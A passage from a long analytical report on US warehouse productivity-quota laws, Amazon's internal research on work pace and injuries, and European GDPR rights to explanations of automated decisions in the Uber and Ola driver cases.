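All three versions also covered employers with 1,000 warehouse workers across the state. The enacted law kept SB 8's broad definition but exempted more of the smaller employers. It also covered more kinds of business, listing eight industry codes, compared with five in SB 8 and four in HB 6907. The change on legal costs matters because, under the 2025 versions, a worker who sued and lost could have had to pay the employer's lawyers.

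OLR (2026) describes four kinds of work standard that count as quotas under the new law:

- a required speed, number of tasks or amount of material in a defined period
- the sorting of a worker's time into performing and not performing tasks
- the recording of time spent on or away from a particular activity
- the ranking of a worker against other workers

Any one of these counts as a quota. California's law covers only the first kind, and only if workers risk discipline for missing it. Seyfarth Shaw's *Productivity Quotas For Warehouse Employees Under The Microscope* (2026), a guide from an employers' law firm, notes that Connecticut's text does not appear to require that risk. If it doesn't, an employer must disclose even a target that it uses only for coaching.

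This definition defeats most of the argument Amazon has made elsewhere. It treats a ranking as a quota even if no one can know the passing speed in advance. It also covers the idle-time limit, which Amazon set in minutes. Averaging speeds over a week wouldn't get around it either, because SB 8's nearly identical definition didn't require the period to fit within a shift, and OLR's account of the enacted law mentions no such requirement.

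### What the Connecticut law bans and requires

A quota in Connecticut may not prevent workers from taking the meal break that state law requires or interfere with their use of the bathroom, including the walk there and back. It may not measure total output over a period shorter than the worker's day, and it may not set a standard based solely on ranking. Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues at the law firm Littler compared the state laws in *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* and found neither of the last two limits in the five earlier ones.

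The ban on shorter periods gives workers time to make up for a slow hour. Suppose an employer expects 100 items an hour over nine working hours, and a conveyor fault cuts a picker's speed to 50 for two hours. The picker would miss an hourly standard twice, but under a daily standard of 900 items would be 100 behind and could catch up by handling about 114 an hour for the other seven hours. That may be too fast, and the law doesn't make the employer excuse the fault. But a daily standard also lets the picker get ahead early in the day and then take a restroom trip without missing a target.

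Jackson Lewis, another employers' law firm, warns that hourly or production-line measures may now be illegal. The ban concerns output, so it probably doesn't cover a limit of 30 idle minutes. An employer could disclose that limit and keep it, if it left workers enough time to use the bathroom.

Employers had until August 1, 2026 to give existing workers a written description of each quota and the possible penalties for missing it. New workers get theirs when hired. When a quota changes, the employer must tell workers, at least orally, before the change takes effect, and follow up in writing within two business days. Employers can't discipline anyone for missing a banned or undisclosed quota. Because the discipline rule refers to the whole list of banned quotas, it covers bathroom use, which California's ban on discipline left out.

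Workers who believe that a quota breaks these rules can ask for their quotas, 90 days of their own speed data and 90 days of aggregated data on similar workers. The employer has 10 calendar days to supply them in English and the worker's primary language. That is less than half the time California allows but more than Minnesota's four business days. Connecticut's rules don't specify what a description of a ranking must contain, such as the peer group or recent cutoffs.

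Connecticut's law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the worker's first data request of the year, or of a lawsuit. The employer then needs "clear and convincing evidence" of another reason, a standard that New York dropped from its law in 2023. A complaint to a manager triggers the presumption in California but not in Connecticut. Connecticut also has no equivalent of California's ban on quotas that prevent compliance with workplace safety rules.

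Workers can sue for damages, a court order and civil penalties, and the attorney general can sue on behalf of a group. The penalties are $1,000 for the first violation, $2,000 for the second and $3,000 for each one after. Sarchet and colleagues point out that the statute doesn't specify whether a court should count each worker as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify 250 workers could owe $1,000 if the court counted one violation or $747,000 if it counted 250.

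No lawsuit under Connecticut's warehouse quota law appears to have become public by December 2026. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm advising employers on the new rules that summer, described none. The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence of compliance, because workers may have had their notices only since August, and a worker's request for data leaves no public record unless someone sues. California's Labor Commissioner wrote to employers asking for their quotas, but Connecticut's law gives no labor agency that job, so nobody is likely to know how many warehouses sent the notices.

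Early data requests may also have produced little. The right to request data began on July 1, 2026, and Epstein Becker Green noted that a request could cover work done before that date. But the duty to keep records began the same day, so an employer that hadn't kept the older data may have had nothing to hand over.

### The business case against the law

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, objected most strongly to the rule on ranking. Freedman (2026), the Chamber's vice president for workplace policy, wrote on its website that "no matter how little an employee produces" relative to others, an employer can't use the comparison to evaluate that person. Freedman predicted that other workers would resent seeing slow colleagues face no consequences.

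The ban covers only standards based "solely" on ranking. Suppose most pickers handle 800 items a day and one handles 200. An employer that had disclosed a quota of 600 could discipline the slow picker for missing it, as long as 600 left time for meals and the bathroom. The employer could also have based the quota on other pickers' output last month, since a number derived from past speeds isn't a ranking. But it couldn't warn the slowest five pickers each week however fast they worked.

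An employer could probably still use a ranking together with a fixed number. The floor in Amazon's 2020 document, which spared anyone above half the expected rate, seems to be allowed if the rate covers a whole day and workers know about it. The word "solely" also creates a loophole, because an employer might add a second condition that almost everyone meets, such as being below 99 percent of the average. A warning for falling a set distance below the group's average might also be allowed, since it compares workers without ranking them. The statute leaves it to judges whether to treat either as a ranking in disguise.

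Freedman has a better point about caution. An employer that combines ranking with something else can't be sure whether its quota is legal, and it may have to pay the worker's legal fees if it guesses wrong. Some employers will therefore drop comparisons that the law allows. If Seyfarth Shaw is right that a standard can be a quota without any threat of discipline, even a bonus for the fastest 10 percent of pickers might be illegal. Such a bonus seems unlikely to hurt the other 90 percent, except by encouraging everyone to hurry.

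SB 8 had included the same ban on comparisons a year earlier, and three committees approved that bill, so the Chamber was also wrong to claim that the ban was new to the 2026 package. But the House had passed a version without the ban, so businesses could reasonably have thought it had been dropped. Complaints about the speed of the process are also fair. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026), leaders certified the emergency bill on February 24, the Senate passed it the next day and the House the day after. The two chambers rejected all ten amendments they voted on, and Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on March 3.

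*Warehouse Mandate Included in Sweeping ‘Emergency’ Bill* (2026), from CBIA, the state's main business association, argued that targets often change daily with order volume and that written disclosures would be a burden. An employer can announce the day's target at the start of the shift and email it afterwards, which shouldn't be hard for a company whose software already calculates it. CBIA and the Chamber both warned that warehouses would leave or avoid the state, but neither offered evidence from states that already had quota laws. Neighboring New York had one, and Rhode Island, also a neighbor, passed one within four months. Neither state's law bans ranking, though, so a company that depends on rankings would still have a reason to prefer those states.

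### Whether the record-keeping rule rewards unwritten standards

Connecticut employers must keep each worker's speed data, the aggregated data and the quota notices for three years. Freedman pointed out that these duties don't apply to employers that don't "assign or require" productivity standards, and predicted that many employers would abandon standards for that reason.

Freedman left out the second half of the exemption. As Seyfarth Shaw describes it, an employer is exempt if it doesn't set quotas "or collect, store, analyze or interpret" work speed data. In ordinary English, someone who doesn't drink or smoke does neither, so an employer would be exempt only if it neither set quotas nor handled speed data in any of these ways. Some employers' lawyers read the exemption more broadly. Ogletree Deakins treats either condition as enough, and Robinson Cole reads it as covering any employer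 that sets no quotas.

This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because under the definitions, work speed data means information about how a worker performs against a quota. An employer with no quotas therefore has no such data, however much its scanners record. Freedman's reading seems right in practice, but only for an employer with none of the four kinds of quota. An employer that ranks workers or limits their idle time would still have to keep records, as would one that calls its quota an expectation.

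An unwritten quota doesn't qualify for the exemption either. If a supervisor tells pickers that anyone who handles fewer than 800 items a day will be fired, that is a quota even if nobody writes it down. The employer has broken the notice rule and can't discipline anyone for missing the number. But a worker who sued would have to prove what the supervisor said, possibly without records, so an employer willing to break the law might benefit from not writing the quota down.

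Quota laws restrict vague judgments less than measured targets. A supervisor who watches the floor and decides that someone is slow, without using a number or a comparison, may not be applying a quota. The worker would then have no notice and no data to check. Workers could be worse off if employers replaced measured targets with impressions, because favoritism is harder to prove than a numerical error.

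Large warehouses probably won't often stop measuring output to qualify for the exemption. Their scanners also track stock and direct workers to items, and storing three years of scans costs little compared with losing that measure. The exemption is more attractive to employers that time workers by hand.

### Rhode Island and Oregon keep the older definition

Oregon's law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 in the state, Fisher Phillips reported. Its definition of a quota, like California's and Washington's, depends on whether workers can be disciplined for falling short, according to Seyfarth Shaw. The law therefore does not specifically address employers that rank their workers.

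Rhode Island considered a bill in 2024 but didn't pass one until 2026. The original 2026 bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026), followed its model so closely that its findings referred to minimum wages in "California and many cities". It gave workers rights but included no deadline for supplying data and no means of enforcement. Lawmakers replaced it with a substitute, and the governor signed the Senate's version on June 18, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026). Some accounts date the law to the public signing ceremony on July 13.

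| | Introduced in January 2026 | Substitute, as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a quota changes | Employer must disclose the change | Written notice at least two days ahead, and no discipline under the new quota until two days after the notice |
| Deadline for data | None | 21 days |
| Limit on data requests | None | One every 90 days, unless discipline is pending or the worker is having a performance review |
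| Presumption of retaliation | No time limit | 90 days |
| Enforcement | None specified | Labor department can order damages and penalties; workers can sue for a court order and legal costs |
| Takes effect | On passage | January 1, 2027 |

The substitute helped workers most by adding enforcement. It also made data easier to request, since notices of new quotas must explain how to do so and a worker facing discipline can ask again without waiting 90 days. But employers still have 21 days to answer, and the law doesn't require them to delay the discipline in the meantime.

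Both versions let workers request their own data and aggregated data without claiming that anything has gone wrong. New York removed this right before its law took effect, and Connecticut doesn't give it. A Rhode Island worker could compare their speed with the group's every three months, although an employer could probably satisfy the request with a single average.

The retaliation rule has a drafting problem that the substitute didn't fix. The presumption applies if an employer punishes a worker "because" the worker used their rights, which is what a presumption is supposed to save the worker from proving. A court may well ignore the word, since otherwise the presumption would do nothing.

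The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026), as enacted, keeps the old definition of a quota, although Connecticut had changed its own three months earlier. A quota still needs a specified speed, or an amount of work, within a period no longer than a shift, and a possible penalty. An employer that ranks workers over a week can therefore make Amazon's argument in Rhode Island almost word for word. It could also argue that nobody can give two days' notice of a cutoff that depends on how fast people will work.

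At the ceremony, Representative Evan Shanley, a sponsor, described the law as protection at a time of "A.I., automation and increased digital and video surveillance", according to the Rhode Island Governor's Office's *Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026). The law requires employers to disclose a target that software has set, if it is a quota. Like AB 701, it doesn't require them to explain how the software arrived at the number, which is closer to the subject of separate state laws on AI decisions at work.

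### The Illinois veto and the federal bill

The Illinois legislature passed HB 2547, which would have applied to large warehouses from January 2026, in January 2025. At the end of February, Faegre Drinker's *New Quota Law Coming to Illinois Warehouse Distribution Centers in 2026* (2025) told employers that the governor was expected to sign it. Governor JB Pritzker vetoed it in March, though he supported its aim. He objected that lawmakers had passed it in the last hours of an outgoing session without consulting his office or the state agencies concerned, and that it would be hard to put into effect. Connecticut's law passed even faster a year later, but the governor there backed it and signed it within a week. Fisher Phillips reported that efforts in Nebraska and Mississippi had also failed by 2024.

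The federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which four Democratic senators introduced on May 2, 2024, would have gone further than any state law in requiring employers to explain discipline. SHRM reported that under the bill, an employer that disciplined a worker for missing a productivity requirement would have had to explain in writing how the worker failed to meet it. The explanation would have had to describe the worker's productivity and compare it with the requirement.

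The letter to a picker warned about a fixed quota might be short, stating that the quota was 900 items and the picker handled 850, 50 too few. Minnesota's rule gives workers 90 days of data but leaves them to do this calculation. A letter about a ranking would presumably have had to state the speed the worker needed to reach, which workers find hard to discover. But the bill, as SHRM describes it, dealt with the gap between the worker's performance and the standard, so an employer could have supplied a complete letter without explaining why the standard was 900.

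The bill addressed that question by limiting how employers set quotas. Like Connecticut's law, it banned output targets for periods shorter than a day. It also banned quotas that violated the American Institute of Industrial Engineers' code of ethics for measuring work, according to Fisher Phillips. Under that rule, an expert might have challenged a target on the grounds that the timing behind it was careless, much as Kermit Mead tried to do at Fafnir in 1963. Such a challenge would have been easier against a target from an engineer's time study than against one from a machine-learning model.

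The federal bill provided for much stronger enforcement than the state laws. It would have created an office in the US Department of Labor that could inspect warehouses and question workers in private, and union representatives could have accompanied the inspectors. Penalties would have ranged from $10,000 to $76,987 per violation, and up to $769,870 for a repeated or willful one. The minimum was close to the $10,500 total that Minnesota had fined Amazon. The bill would also have required federal regulators to propose an ergonomics standard within three years, a national counterpart to the safety standard that California's lawmakers cut from AB 701.

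Business groups objected to the bill's paperwork and to the role it gave unions, and Fisher Phillips said from the start that the bill was unlikely to pass. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress had enacted no warehouse quota law by December 2026.

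## What warehouse workers gained, 2022 to 2026

By December 2026 six states had quota laws in force, and California's was almost five years old. There is little public evidence of what workers gained from them, and no published study appears to have estimated the effect of any quota law on discipline, work speed or injuries. Research inside Amazon suggests that the pace of work affects injuries, but it tested changes to the work itself, which quota laws mostly leave to the employer.

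### Notices, data, discipline and money

Written notices are the best-documented gain, but the evidence for them is weak. The California Labor Commissioner's figure of about 4,900 workers, which CalMatters reported in June 2024, was a forecast of how many would receive notices. California doesn't appear to have published a count of notices delivered, and no other state appears to have published even an estimate.

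In New York, workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, which employs about 6,000 people, say little has changed. Their union helped pass the state's quota law in 2022 and a warehouse injury prevention law in 2024. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* quotes workers' complaints that Amazon had sidestepped one law and ignored the other. The foundation supports the union's campaign, so its article is not neutral, and unhappy members may not speak for the whole building. A coalition of labor and community groups wrote to New York's labor department in October 2026, according to the Teamsters' press release *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The department took the complaints seriously enough to open an investigation of JFK8 in early November, more than three years after the quota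 law took effect.

Nobody has published a count of workers' requests for their own speed data in any state. Minnesota should have produced the most data, because employers there must hand over 90 days of records whenever they dismiss someone, but the state has not reported whether employers comply.

There is also no public record of an employer withdrawing a warning because of a quota law. California's case against Amazon could eventually lead to withdrawals if the company loses its appeal and workers challenge the warnings they received without a written quota.

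When Amazon resumed speed discipline in October 2020 after its pandemic pause, only the slowest 3 percent of workers were subject to it, down from 5 percent before the pause. By September 2024 the threshold was back at 5 percent, according to the Senate HELP Committee. In a warehouse with 3,000 eligible workers, the increase would expose 150 people a week to a warning instead of 90. The date of the increase is not public, so it may have come before or after the first quota laws.

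No state appears to have announced back pay or damages for any worker under a quota law. The largest sum, Amazon's $5.9 million in California, is a penalty and was still under appeal when last reported. No successful claim for California's $750 penalty, or for damages in Minnesota or Connecticut, has become public.

Workers have lost much more to injuries. Wajdy Bzezi, who works at JFK8, developed a hand condition in 2024 after repeatedly pulling items from a metal shelf. He could not work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments, Open Society Foundations reported. In a national University of Illinois Chicago survey of Amazon warehouse workers, 69 percent had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job, and 34 percent had done so at least three times (Fortune, 2023).

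That survey is the main one since AB 701 took effect. It had 98 questions, and 1,484 workers at 451 sites in 42 states responded online. People in pain may have been more likely to answer, so the true percentages could be lower. The survey also can't show whether quota laws helped, because only California, New York and Minnesota had them in force when it came out, and an average of three respondents per site is too few to compare warehouses.

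### Breaks and the pace of work

No state publishes the quotas that employers disclose, so it is impossible to say whether quotas have fallen. In 2022 the California Labor Commissioner's Office lacked data on quotas at high-injury warehouses, and it still doesn't appear to have published any.

The available testimony is discouraging. At the June 2024 press conference on Amazon's fines, two and a half years after AB 701 took effect, workers from the Moreno Valley warehouse described intense stress from trying to meet changing targets and avoid being the slowest in their departments. Washington's investigators found in 2025 that Safeway workers still lacked time for breaks, but that was within a year of the state's law taking effect. Regulators cited both workplaces, so other employers may have done better.

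Some workers had the information that quota laws are supposed to provide and still faced a demanding pace. Senate HELP Committee staff interviewed several pickers at robotics warehouses in 2023, and all of them knew exactly how many items an hour Amazon expected. Three said 350 and another said 450. Amazon's researchers had estimated that back injuries became a concern above about 216 items an hour.

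### Amazon's research on speed and injuries

The committee learned of that estimate, and of Amazon's other research on the subject, from testimony in a Washington state case about the company's safety record. Amazon gave the committee only eight internal documents on the studies, without the underlying data or any emails. The December 2024 report by the committee's Democratic majority therefore relies on partial evidence, and its tone is hostile to the company. But the documents contain specific findings by Amazon's own staff.

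The largest study, Project Soteria, began after injuries fell unexpectedly to 40 percent below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic. It tested 42 possible causes, using more than four million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. Injuries were most closely related to customer demand, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted.

Soteria also found that at some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for speed. The researchers thought stress and fear of dismissal were responsible, and they concluded that suspending speed warnings had helped to reduce injuries. They also estimated that 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a full-time worker 15 percent less likely to report an injury.

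These results are suggestive, but several things changed at about the same time during the pandemic, which makes their effects hard to separate. In early March 2020 Amazon stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, and two weeks later it suspended speed warnings. Customer demand and staffing were changing too. A worker who is already hurt may also slow down, receive a warning and report the injury afterwards, in which case the warning did not cause it. The finding on time off may reflect fewer reports rather than fewer injuries, because people who can stay home when they are sore may be less likely to report an injury.

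Amazon's leaders rejected a request to keep the suspension and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity. In 2022 they had another internal team, Core AI, review Soteria's work. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. Workers who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100. The team suggested that some workers were slower and also more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty".

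Soteria and Core AI could both be right. Strong, experienced pickers may be both faster and less likely to get hurt, which would make speed look safe in a comparison between people. A picker who normally handles 150 items an hour could still face extra risk at 250. Core AI had no data on the rates Amazon expected, and it acknowledged that workers rushing to meet a high target might get hurt more often. It also could not follow individuals over time, so it may have counted people slowed by an earlier injury as naturally slow. Core AI did not test what happens when an employer raises or lowers the required pace, which is the question that matters for a quota law.

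Elderwand, a smaller project, studied pickers in robotics warehouses and proposed a limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 items a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000.

Elderwand's estimate of the benefit is less reliable than the limit itself. The project predicted that the limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 percent. The limit would cut the average number of items by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the researchers probably assumed that risk falls in proportion to the work. But they also found that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. If that is a relative increase, removing 458 items would lower the risk by only 3 or 4 percent.

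Amazon tried using software to enforce the limit by making pickers take breaks, and in its reply to the committee it said this was ineffective. However, an Amazon witness testified that technical problems had kept the software from enforcing the limit, so the limit itself remains untested. The test was also too small to show an effect on injuries, as the project's document had said beforehand.

Amazon also argues that there is no trade-off between speed and safety, because its deliveries got faster between 2019 and 2023 while its injury rate fell. But the company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing workers harder. If so, the trend is weak evidence of what happens when workers have to move faster.

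Amazon's best evidence is the Washington ruling, made after testimony criticizing Soteria, that the state had not shown the pace to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. Regulators were still contesting it in December 2024, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. The ruling means the state failed to prove its case at the warehouses it cited, and it is weaker evidence that speed is harmless everywhere.

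### Injury rates since the first laws

US employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid or that lead to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. The usual measure is the number of these recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in a year, and it includes a small number of illnesses. The Senate HELP Committee gives these national rates:

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
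| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Between 2021, the last year before AB 701, and 2023, Amazon's rate fell by 14 percent and the rate for all large warehouses fell by 19 percent. Most of the workers in each group were in states without a quota law, so these figures can't show what effect the laws had.

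Much of the public argument about Amazon's progress on injuries comes from the choice of starting year, and neither side's figure is false. Amazon advertises a 28 percent drop in its injury rate since 2019, its worst recent year. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, reported in *Same Day Injury* that the rate had fallen by less than 2 percent by 2023, three years after Amazon promised to halve it. That figure fits a baseline of 2020, an unusual year because the pandemic had pushed the rate down.

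Amazon aimed to halve its injury rate by 2025, but its 2024 rate was still more than 80 percent above that target, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). That means the rate had fallen by less than a tenth from the baseline. About 38 percent of Amazon's workers were in buildings where the rate rose between 2023 and 2024. The Center is a coalition that campaigns against Amazon's practices, but it based its figures on data the company sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

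Amazon says injuries that cause people to miss work fell by 75 percent between 2019 and 2023. Part of that drop may come from giving injured workers lighter jobs instead of sending them home. The Nation (2024) reported an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, that found 5.1 "light duty" injuries per 100 workers at Amazon and 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon replied that the reporting categories are subjective and that competitors use different codes. If that is true, the total injury rate is a better guide than any one category.

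The newest official figure for the whole industry, from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, is 4.5 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2025. The committee's comparable figure for 2023 was 4.8, though the two may cover slightly different groups of warehouses. Injuries were falling elsewhere too. The bureau found that private employers in all industries reported 3 percent fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in 2024, the third annual drop in a row.

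Minnesota had a record low workplace injury and illness rate in 2025, with an estimated 64,800 cases, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Minnesota Reports Record-Low Estimated Workplace Injury and Illness Rate for 2025* (2026). These figures are not good evidence that the state's quota law reduced injuries, because they cover every industry, including the state hospitals, which had the highest rate, and the national total also fell that year.

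### How to measure the effect of a quota law

A researcher could estimate a law's effect by subtracting the change in injury rates in states without a law from the change in California:

effect = (California after − California before) − (other states after − other states before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that California's rate fell from 6.0 to 5.0 injuries per 100 workers while the rate in the other states fell from 5.5 to 4.9. The declines are 1.0 and 0.6, so the estimated effect of the law is 0.4 fewer injuries per 100 workers. This assumes that California would have followed the same trend as the other states without the law. A researcher could check whether the trends matched before 2022, but even if they did, they might have diverged later without the law.

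The data for this already exist. OSHA publishes injury records for individual warehouses, which the committee used for its comparison of Amazon with other companies. The rate for a site or a group of sites is:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The comparison group would have to exclude New York and Minnesota starting in 2023, Washington starting in 2024 and Oregon starting in 2025, because their own laws took effect in those years.

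Random variation would be a minor problem in California. If its covered warehouses employ 110,000 people and record 5 injuries per 100 workers each year, the total is about 5,500, and chance alone would typically move it by only 1 or 2 percent. It is harder to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed.

Amazon's rate dropped sharply in 2020, during the pandemic, and partly rebounded in 2021, so a study that used only those two years as its baseline could get a misleading answer. Including 2017 to 2019 would help. It would also be better to leave out illnesses, which fell by 26 percent nationally in 2025, largely because respiratory cases dropped. Injuries fell by only 1.5 percent.

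Amazon is large enough to distort average injury rates. In 2023 it ran 168 of the 255 US warehouses with more than 1,000 workers, and its injury rate has been nearly double that of other companies. If it opened several buildings in California, the state's rate could rise even if every existing warehouse became safer. A study should therefore follow the same buildings over time and estimate the effect on Amazon separately. Comparing Amazon's buildings in California with its buildings elsewhere would also hold company policy constant, but if Amazon changed its policies nationwide in response to AB 701, the comparison would miss the benefit of those changes.

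Recorded injury rates may also change because of changes in reporting. In its report, the committee accuses Amazon's on-site first-aid staff of delaying referrals to doctors, which would keep some injuries out of the official count. Amazon denies this and says that OSHA found only small clerical errors in its records. A quota law could raise the recorded rate if workers felt safer reporting injuries. Cases with days away from work are harder to hide than minor ones, but as the dispute over light duty shows, employers can lower that count too by giving injured workers lighter tasks instead of time off.

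Overlapping safety rules make the quota laws' effects harder to isolate. Minnesota's ergonomics law took effect in January 2024, five months after its quota law, and annual data can't separate the two. New York is more promising because its quota law took effect in June 2023 and its injury reduction law in June 2025, so 2024 was a full calendar year with only the quota law. California is the best place for a study because it had one new warehouse law and the longest record. But the state issued no fines until late 2023, so 2022 may show little effect.

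Federal inspections could also affect the results. OSHA has a national program that gives warehouses special attention, and it renewed the program for five years in August 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). Comparing states removes the program's effect only if inspectors are about equally active in every state.

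A study of injuries would still not show whether employers lowered quotas or withdrew warnings. Researchers would need the employers' own records, which California state agencies can demand after a complaint but have not published.

### Disclosing the pace or changing it

No one has tested whether telling warehouse workers their quota reduces injuries. Amazon did test or estimate the effects of several changes to the work itself:

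| Change | Evidence | Reported result | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending speed warnings | All US warehouses, 2020 | Contributed to a fall in injuries | Amazon resumed warnings in October 2020 |
| More flexible time off | Comparison of workers in 2020 | 15 percent lower likelihood of a reported injury for each 15 hours | Amazon's leaders rejected a trial |
| Moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift | One Washington warehouse, April to June 2021 | 50 percent fewer muscle and joint injuries | No sign that this program became permanent |
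| Limiting picks to 1,940 a shift | Estimate from the Elderwand project | 19.1 percent lower risk | Amazon did not adopt the limit |
| More frequent safety meetings for new workers | Pilot in 2023 | Fewer muscle and joint injuries | Unclear whether it went beyond the pilot |

The job rotation trial is the most interesting because the slowdown seems to have been temporary. Pickers' average speed fell from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300 by the end. But the trial covered only one building for about three months, and a 50 percent drop there could easily be smaller in a larger trial.

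Soteria also identified changes that would let Amazon raise the picking rate from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries. These included increasing unpaid time off by more than 600 percent and filling every position. If a law had required Amazon to disclose only the rate of 341, workers could not have learned from the disclosure whether the company had made those changes.

Disclosure could increase or reduce injuries. A worker who knows the required speed can stop rushing once they are sure to meet it, and can challenge a quota that leaves no time for breaks. But a worker who learns they are 20 items short may start skipping safe lifting techniques. If Soteria was right about fear of dismissal, a clear notice might reduce stress for people well above the quota and increase it for people just below. The effect probably depends on whether workers can get an excessive quota changed.

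Ergonomics rules, which require employers to fit the work to the human body, apply whether or not workers make a request. New York's 2024 law requires large warehouses to evaluate jobs for the risk of muscle and joint injuries and to reduce that risk. A warehouse with a ranking system has the same duties under these rules as one with a fixed quota, so Amazon's argument about the definition of a quota would not help it.

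These rules have their own weaknesses. A hazardous pace is harder to prove than a missing notice, as Washington's defeat in the Amazon case showed. A specific limit, such as a maximum number of lifts per shift, would be easier to enforce than a general duty, but it would be hard to set one number for a warehouse that handles both paperbacks and furniture. Penalties can also be small. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that federal fines for more than 50 safety violations at Amazon over two years came to less than $300,000. As in Minnesota, a company that contests a federal citation doesn't have to fix the hazard while the case is pending.

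There is also no published evidence yet that Minnesota's or New York's ergonomics law has reduced warehouse injuries.

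## Individual rights to an explanation in Europe, 2018 to 2026

The US quota laws make employers disclose a target but not the study or model behind it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, formally requires more. It applies to almost any organization that handles personal data, and it entitles people to information about the logic of some automated decisions that affect them. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have used it to find out why software closed their accounts or cut their pay. They won most of the important points on appeal in April 2023, but six months later a court found that Uber still hadn't complied.

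### What the GDPR entitles a worker to

Articles 13 and 14 require an organization that collects someone's data to tell that person what it will use the data for and how long it will keep the data. Under Article 15, anyone can ask for a copy of their data without giving a reason, and the organization has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complicated. A European driver can ask for nearly everything the company holds about them, including location records, customer ratings and notes about suspected fraud, whereas a California warehouse worker can get 90 days of speed data after saying that a quota made them miss a break.

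Organizations that make certain automated decisions must also disclose that they do so, describe the likely consequences and give "meaningful information about the logic involved." Article 22 defines these as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them about as seriously. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. Where a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can still give their side, contest the result and insist that a human step in.

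Because the GDPR's clear right to the logic covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a worker whose manager decides with help from software can get the data but has no clear right to the logic. The Platform Work Directive, a later EU law, addresses this gap for app-based workers. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or the reasons for one person's result. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding.

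### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

British drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber and Ola operated in Europe through Dutch companies. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had just won a UK Supreme Court case against Uber, led a group of UK drivers and one Portuguese driver in three cases, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). Worker Info Exchange, an organization that helps workers get their data, supported them.

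The Amsterdam District Court decided all three cases in March 2021. It found that Ola had used a wholly automated system to make deductions from one driver's earnings. It ordered the company to explain the logic by telling the driver the main criteria and the part they played in the decision, so that the driver could check whether it was correct. According to the Dutch legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognized a right to such an explanation.

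Uber did better in that round. It told the court that its software only flagged suspected fraud, and that members of a specialist team investigated and had to agree before closing an account. The judges accepted that these decisions were not solely automated. They also thought that automated matching of drivers to passengers did not affect drivers seriously enough for the rules on solely automated decisions to apply.

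A month later, the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a separate case and ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But Uber had not appeared in court, so the court did not consider the company's evidence about its review team.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the three original cases on April 4, 2023, mostly in the drivers' favor. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, drivers in one case wanted to know how Uber's "batched matching" system assigned rides, how its software set prices before a trip and how it calculated average ratings. Ola's drivers asked for their "fraud probability score," their "earnings profile" and the company's basis for allocating journeys. In the third case, drivers wanted the data behind Uber's decision to close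 their accounts for alleged fraud.

The court treated ride assignment, pricing, ratings, fraud scores and deactivations as automated decisions. Including ride assignment was a large step, because no single ride matters much to a driver, even though rides together make up the driver's income. A driver who completes 100 rides a week at an average of €12 would lose €60 a week, or about €3,100 a year, if a change in the matching software lowered that average by 5 percent. The driver would have trouble noticing the change from any one trip.

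### Token review and trade secrets

The appeal court concluded that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications its reviewers had or how much they could influence the result, and nobody at the company had spoken to the drivers first. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, identifies these details about what real involvement requires as the significant part of the ruling.

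Employers can easily add a human reviewer whose influence on decisions is hard to judge from outside. One check is how often reviewers overrule the software. Reviewers who confirm 1,000 flags out of 1,000 may be rubber-stamping, although they would also confirm every flag if the software were very accurate. If Amazon's managers often drop the warnings that its software proposes, as Stephens said, a European court would probably not treat those warnings as solely automated, and a picker would have a weaker claim than an Uber driver to an explanation of the software's logic.

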